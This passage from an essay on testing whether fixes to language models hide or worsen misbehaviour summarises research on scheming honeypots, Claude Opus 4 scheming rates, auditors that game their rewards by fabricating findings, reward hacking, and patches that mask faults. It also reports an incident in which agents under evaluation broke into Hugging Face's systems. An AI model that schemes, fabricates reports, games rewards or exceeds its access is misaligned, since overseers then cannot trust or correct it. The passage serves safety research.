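This makes withdrawal a less informative test. Deleting a line from the system prompt shows how the current model behaves without it, but doesn't change the answers the model gave while the line was there. In the invented goblin example, two developers could delete their patches today and both measure 2 mentions per 1,000 answers. But if one patch had cleaned the saved outputs and the other had not, their models two generations later would differ by a factor of more than 2.5 (1.52 compared with 3.98). To detect an effect like this, a developer would have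 to train one successor on outputs from the patched model and another on outputs from an unpatched copy, a comparison with no equivalent in the clinical trials.

Deleting a prompt line doesn't undo its effect on later models that were trained on answers it influenced. To undo that effect, the developer would have to find those answers and replace them in the training data. This is possible only if somebody recorded which prompts and filters were active when the model wrote each answer.

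However, inheritance can also be a good reason to patch. A patch that cleans the saved outputs can improve every later model trained on them, whereas one patient's ibuprofen never makes another patient's headaches rarer. Advice to take painkillers on fewer days a month doesn't account for that benefit. In OpenAI's case, the goblins spread because the company didn't yet know which reward was responsible. Finding the reward in November 2025, when OpenAI first measured the rise, might have helped GPT-5.5, but making fewer fixes would not have.

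## Testing whether past fixes did harm, and deciding on the next one

Developers can judge a patch by comparing complaints before and after it, which is the quickest comparison but tends to make patches look better than they are.

### Why complaints fall after a useless patch

Suppose users report a chatbot's flattery 10 times a week on average, and the developer adds a patch after a week with 15 reports. Even if the patch does nothing, the best prediction for the following week is 10 reports, a fall of a third. Withdrawal studies without a control group have the same problem.

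If the reports arrive independently, about one week in 12 will have 15 or more. A developer who patched after each of those weeks would make about four patches a year for a problem that never changed, and 11 times out of 12 the next week would have fewer than 15 reports.

The same effect can hide harm. If the patch raises the average from 10 reports a week to 12, the developer will probably still see a fall from 15 to about 12, and may record an improvement of 20%. Averaging over several weeks before and after the patch helps, but the number of reports also depends on how many people use the chatbot and whether the problem has been in the news.

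Giving the patch to a random half of conversations is fairer, because other changes from week to week then affect both halves. But there may be too few reports for this to work. If the patch makes flattery a fifth more common, the unpatched half will average 5 reports a week and the patched half 6. The expected gap would take about 44 weeks to reach twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). Tests are much faster, since the developer can give the model thousands of tasks without waiting for reports.

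### The removal test

A removal test takes the patch out of a copy of the model and measures how the copy behaves. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Log each fix when making it, along with the reason for it.
2. Keep the version of the model from just before the fix.
3. Remove the fix in a test copy, leaving the version that people use alone.
4. Compare the copies with and without the fix, using tests that nobody used to design it.
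5. Train one successor on data from the patched model and another on data from an unpatched copy, then compare them in the same way.

The log should record what prompted the fix. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that developers record what they observed during training, such as a failed test or alarming written reasoning, and how they responded. They might have gone back to an earlier version, added fine-tuning examples or changed a training task. Someone can later use such a log to check whether a patch followed an unusually bad week.

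A log also shows how much correction a model has had. Apollo Research argues that each response to a warning sign may be reasonable, but that a developer who keeps responding until the signs disappear is in effect optimising the model to stop producing them. For example, a developer might fine-tune the model on nicer-looking reasoning each time they see troubling reasoning. After enough rounds, this is hard to distinguish from penalising the troubling reasoning directly.

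Suppose a developer patches ten faults, and each patch has a one in five chance of hiding its fault from the tests instead of removing it. On average, two hidden faults will remain, and there is an 89% chance of at least one. The model will still pass all ten tests. Masked faults can therefore accumulate even if no patch causes rebound.

#### Choosing the tests

Rerunning the prompts that led to a fix mostly shows whether the model learned those prompts. New tests should cover the same misbehaviour in different situations, and preferably look like ordinary work. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) built coding tasks inside the code that Google uses for its own alignment research. The tasks gave Gemini models a chance to scheme, meaning to pursue unintended goals covertly. The models sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when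 the prompt included instructions that encouraged them to act more independently or gave them a hidden goal, but they did not scheme in a realistic setting without such instructions. They seldom recognised that they were being tested, and when they did, it was usually because of the added instructions. Developers who want to observe natural behaviour should therefore use ordinary prompts as well as ordinary tasks.

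Another option is an automated auditor, a language model that questions other models to find hidden faults. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) found that auditors can also game their rewards. With their first two scoring methods, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. Having a judge compare pairs of investigations worked better, and including models with no planted fault kept false alarms rare. Auditors trained this way could be useful for a removal test because they didn't help design the patch. But Rosu and Wang also cite earlier work in which existing auditing systems largely failed against models hardened against them, so a clean audit doesn't prove that a patch removed a fault.

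### Comparing two successors

The final step of the procedure tests whether a patch has affected later models through their training data. The table below uses invented numbers to show three possible results for the successor trained on patched data. The patch is a line in the system prompt, and the rates are misbehaviours per 1,000 tasks.

| Data used to train the successor | Patch on | Patch off | What the result indicates |
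|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | 8 | 20 | The baseline for comparison |
| Patched | 8 | 30 | Rebound |
| Patched | 8 | 20 | The patch left the cause untouched |
| Patched | 8 | 10 | A real improvement |

Users would see the same rate of 8 whichever result occurred, so nobody could tell these results apart by monitoring the deployed model. With the patch off, the difference from the baseline is the effect of the patched data, which is 10 more cases per 1,000 tasks if there was rebound and 10 fewer if there was a real improvement.

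The baseline is essential because, without it, a patch looks more valuable the more harm it has done. If the developer tested only the successor with rebound, it would find that deleting the line raised misbehaviour from 8 to 30 cases per 1,000 tasks, and might conclude that the patch was preventing 22. In the baseline successor, the same line prevents only 12.

These differences are too small to measure reliably with 1,000 tasks per successor. The gap between 20 and 30 has a standard error of about 7, so chance could easily produce it. With 5,000 tasks each, the expected counts are 100 and 150, and the gap of 50 has a standard error of about 16. Training results also vary by chance, as they did in Wong's experiments, so it is better to train several small successors on each kind of data than one large one.

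#### Why masking needs a second measure

A score of 10 with the patch off shows improvement only if the test detects misbehaviour equally well in both successors. Suppose it catches every case in the baseline successor, but training on the patched data has given the other successor a subtler form of misbehaviour that the test misses half the time. The true rate is then 20, the same as the baseline's. If the test catches only a third of cases, the true rate is 30, and misbehaviour has rebounded despite the lower score.

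To find out, people can read a random 500 of the 990 answers, out of 1,000, that the test would pass. They would expect to find no missed cases if the improvement is real, about 5 if the true rate is 20 in 1,000, and about 10 if it is 30 in 1,000. The readers should not know which successor wrote each answer, since anyone who expects a patch to have worked may be more forgiving of borderline cases.

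The second measure should also have different weaknesses from the first, so another monitor that reads the same written reasoning would be a poor choice.

### What developers can do that doctors cannot

A developer can copy a model, apply a fix to only one of the copies and restore the other to last year's version, which a doctor testing a triptan can't do with a patient. The developer can also run several versions in parallel from the same starting point.

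Exact copies also allow unusually precise control groups. In an experiment from *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026), one copy of a model earned a reward nine times in ten for a particular sequence of answers and one time in ten for anything else. A second copy received the same rewards at the same points, whatever it answered. The experiment tests whether the first copy later learns faster than the second. But faster learning could have more than one explanation, because the two copies also practised different answers.

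A developer could test a penalty similarly, by giving a twin the same penalties at the same points in training, whether or not it had misbehaved. If both copies became worse, the penalties probably disrupted training in general. If only the copy penalised for its own misbehaviour became worse, the cause would more likely be what it learned from the penalty. To test fine-tuning, the developer could train the twin on the same number of unrelated examples. This control matters because, in Wang's work, fine-tuning on harmless text alone made one model recommend suicide more often.

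Restored versions are useful even to outsiders. With Anthropic's permission, Apollo Research compared an early version of Claude Opus 4 with the released one. The released version schemed half as often when the prompt supplied no goal, but the two versions didn't differ significantly when the prompt pushed them strongly towards a goal. Either test alone would have been misleading. Apollo Research also found it hard to separate a model's willingness to scheme from its ability. In addition, comparing two versions doesn't show which of the changes between them caused a difference.

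Such comparisons need not require a large organisation. vigji's test of Olmo 3 for reward-seeking was a course project.

### What makes the test difficult

Deleting a line from a prompt is easy, but training two successors of a leading model just to evaluate one patch would be too expensive. Smaller models are an affordable substitute, though a patch that is harmless in them may still do harm in a large model.

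Developers also tend to make several fixes together. Five patches can be on or off in 32 combinations. Removing them one at a time requires only five test copies, but if a prompt line and an output filter both stop the same misbehaviour, removing either one changes little, so each seems unnecessary. The developer should therefore also test a copy with all five removed. Alternatively, eight well-chosen combinations are enough to estimate the average effect of each patch, provided that the patches don't interact much. OpenAI's April 2025 update is a reason not to assume this, because each of its changes had looked beneficial separately.

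A patch is hardest to test when it has been trained into the weights. Comparing the current model with the version from before the patch would mix the patch's effects with those of all later training. A proper test would repeat the later training from that earlier version, without the patch, and compare the result with the current model. This takes a lot of compute, and it is impossible if nobody kept the earlier version or the data.

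Developers can make this easier by planning ahead. Apollo Research describes two responses to reward hacking that appears partway through training: repair the faulty scoring and restart from a point before the hacking began, or continue from the current model and add training to overwrite the behaviour. Restarting wastes some computing but produces a model that never learned the hack. Overwriting is quicker, but the developer can't be sure what remains of the behaviour.

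The developer could also put the patch in a separate set of added weights that can be detached. GRAFT, the method Hu and colleagues tested, already does this with what a model learns from flagged hacks. Cloud reports a similar effect at a larger scale, where Qwen3-32B learned from other models' work without picking up the reward hacking it contained. Nobody has shown that this works for patches generally. If the developer kept training the model with the patch attached, the main weights would adapt to it, and detaching it would no longer restore the model as it was before the patch.

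### Searching for the cause

A removal test can show that a cause remains, but not what it is. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for describing the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They hope that measurements will let researchers test arguments about these pressures, which have so far been mostly qualitative, and that knowing the pressures behind a misaligned trait will lead to fixes for its root cause.

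A simpler calculation shows why measuring them matters. Suppose a model trains equally on 40 kinds of task and cheats equally often on each. Cheating raises the average score by 0.50 on one task, which has a broken test, and by 0.02 on each of the other 39. The total is 0.50 + 39 × 0.02, or 1.28, so repairing the broken test, the most obvious cause, would remove only 39% of the pressure to cheat.

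Apollo Research similarly distinguishes localised causes, such as a broken reward or bad fine-tuning data, from diffuse ones that run through much of the training. Localised causes are easier to fix, and Apollo worries that teams under pressure to release a model will conclude too readily that they have found one.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to explore one possible diffuse cause, the hypothesis that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. This is presumably because attention to the score can help on every task, while a habit suited to one task helps only there. If this is right, repeated patching could cause a kind of rebound, because adding a new training task for every fault makes training more varied and so may encourage reward-seeking, even though each new task works as intended. So far this is a prediction from a toy model, but a developer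 could test it by comparing successors trained with and without the added tasks.

#### Narrowing down the cause

Saved versions of the model can help locate the cause. Apollo Research suggests finding two versions that are close together in training but behave very differently, then examining only the data used between them. If training is divided into 64 intervals, the developer can test the version in the middle, see which half contains the change and repeat. Six tests will narrow a sudden change down to one interval. If the misbehaviour rises gradually, the cause is more likely to be spread across the training data.

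Finding a suspect reward or suspect data in that interval shows only a correlation. To test for causation, the developer should repeat the training from just before the change, without that reward or data.

A repair aimed at the cause can also go wrong. Puria (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Puria's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. Some models seem to follow automated graders to the letter but try harder to understand what people want. Suppose a developer removed general information about automated graders from the training data to discourage score-seeking. The model might still learn to follow instructions too literally, but no longer associate that habit with automated graders, so the habit could spread to its work for people. Puria doesn't consider this the most likely outcome, and supports removing information about specific tests. But the example shows that a repair aimed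 at the cause needs a removal test as much as any other fix.

#### Who should do the testing

The team that made a patch may not be the best judge of it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who see only the finished model will miss problems that arose earlier. Its example is an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo Research staff to work inside OpenAI for four months and examine, among other things, whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls.

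Apollo Research has an interest in this argument, since it wants to do such assessments itself. Its case for examining training is still sensible, because an outsider with only the final model can't rerun training with a patch left out. Outside assessors can also work while training is under way, so they need not delay a release.

### Choosing between a patch and a repair

If a misbehaviour could seriously harm people, the developer should patch it immediately while looking for the cause. Prompt lines, output filters and rollbacks are the best immediate patches. The developer should record which answers the patch influenced before any of them go into training data.

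*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare absolute prohibitions with rules that an agent learns from experience. A prohibition makes sense when a single violation could end a deployment, but it can't adapt if it turns out to be mistaken. For example, a filter that blocks every request for a dangerous pathogen's genome may be justified even if it occasionally frustrates a researcher, but one that blocks every compliment to prevent flattery would not be.

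If the misbehaviour is minor and the developer knows its cause, repairing the cause may be enough. If a model mentions goblins too often, for example, the repair can wait for the next model. The developer can then remove the reward that favours goblins. Similarly, a coding model can be given easier problems so that honest attempts succeed more often. Such repairs also avoid the work of maintaining a patch.

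In many other cases the developer needs both a patch and a repair. If the model misbehaves 20 times per 1,000 tasks without the patch and 8 times with it, the patch is worth keeping until a repair lowers the rate without it. If that rate falls to 10, the patch prevents only 2 cases per 1,000 tasks, and the developer can delete it if it makes other answers worse.

Even when the successors show rebound, the developer should leave the patch on for now, because switching it off would expose users to 30 cases of misbehaviour per 1,000 tasks instead of 8. It should stop training on the data the patch affected and replace the harmful answers. Then it should train another successor and check that the rate without the patch has fallen back to 20 or lower.

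A successful repair also needs retesting after any later training that rewards only task completion, even if there is no obvious misbehaviour. In the model that Brennan and colleagues use, an agent learns how often its environment rewards following a rule and how often it rewards breaking the rule to finish a task. An agent that has experienced 80 occasions of the first kind and 20 of the second breaks the rule 20% of the time. If later training rewards only finishing the task, the agent will break the rule 36% of the time after 25 more occasions and half the time after 60. An agent with ten times as much earlier experience would take 600 occasions to reach half. Brennan and colleagues also ran experiments with small neural networks, but these don't establish that language models learn in the same way.

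They also find that an agent with a fixed balance between following rules and completing tasks increasingly favours the task as the task becomes more valuable. A penalty that prevents cheating on small coding jobs might therefore fail on more valuable ones, so the tests should include some of these.

Painkillers have 10-day and 15-day thresholds, but no evidence supports a similar numerical limit on patches. To find one, researchers would have to give otherwise identical models different numbers of patches and see whether harm began at a particular number. Apollo Research acknowledges that nobody yet knows how much of this repeated correction is acceptable, and would like a common measure that developers could report. Until such a measure exists, developers should run a removal test whenever a patch changes the weights, and before using a patched model's outputs to train a successor.
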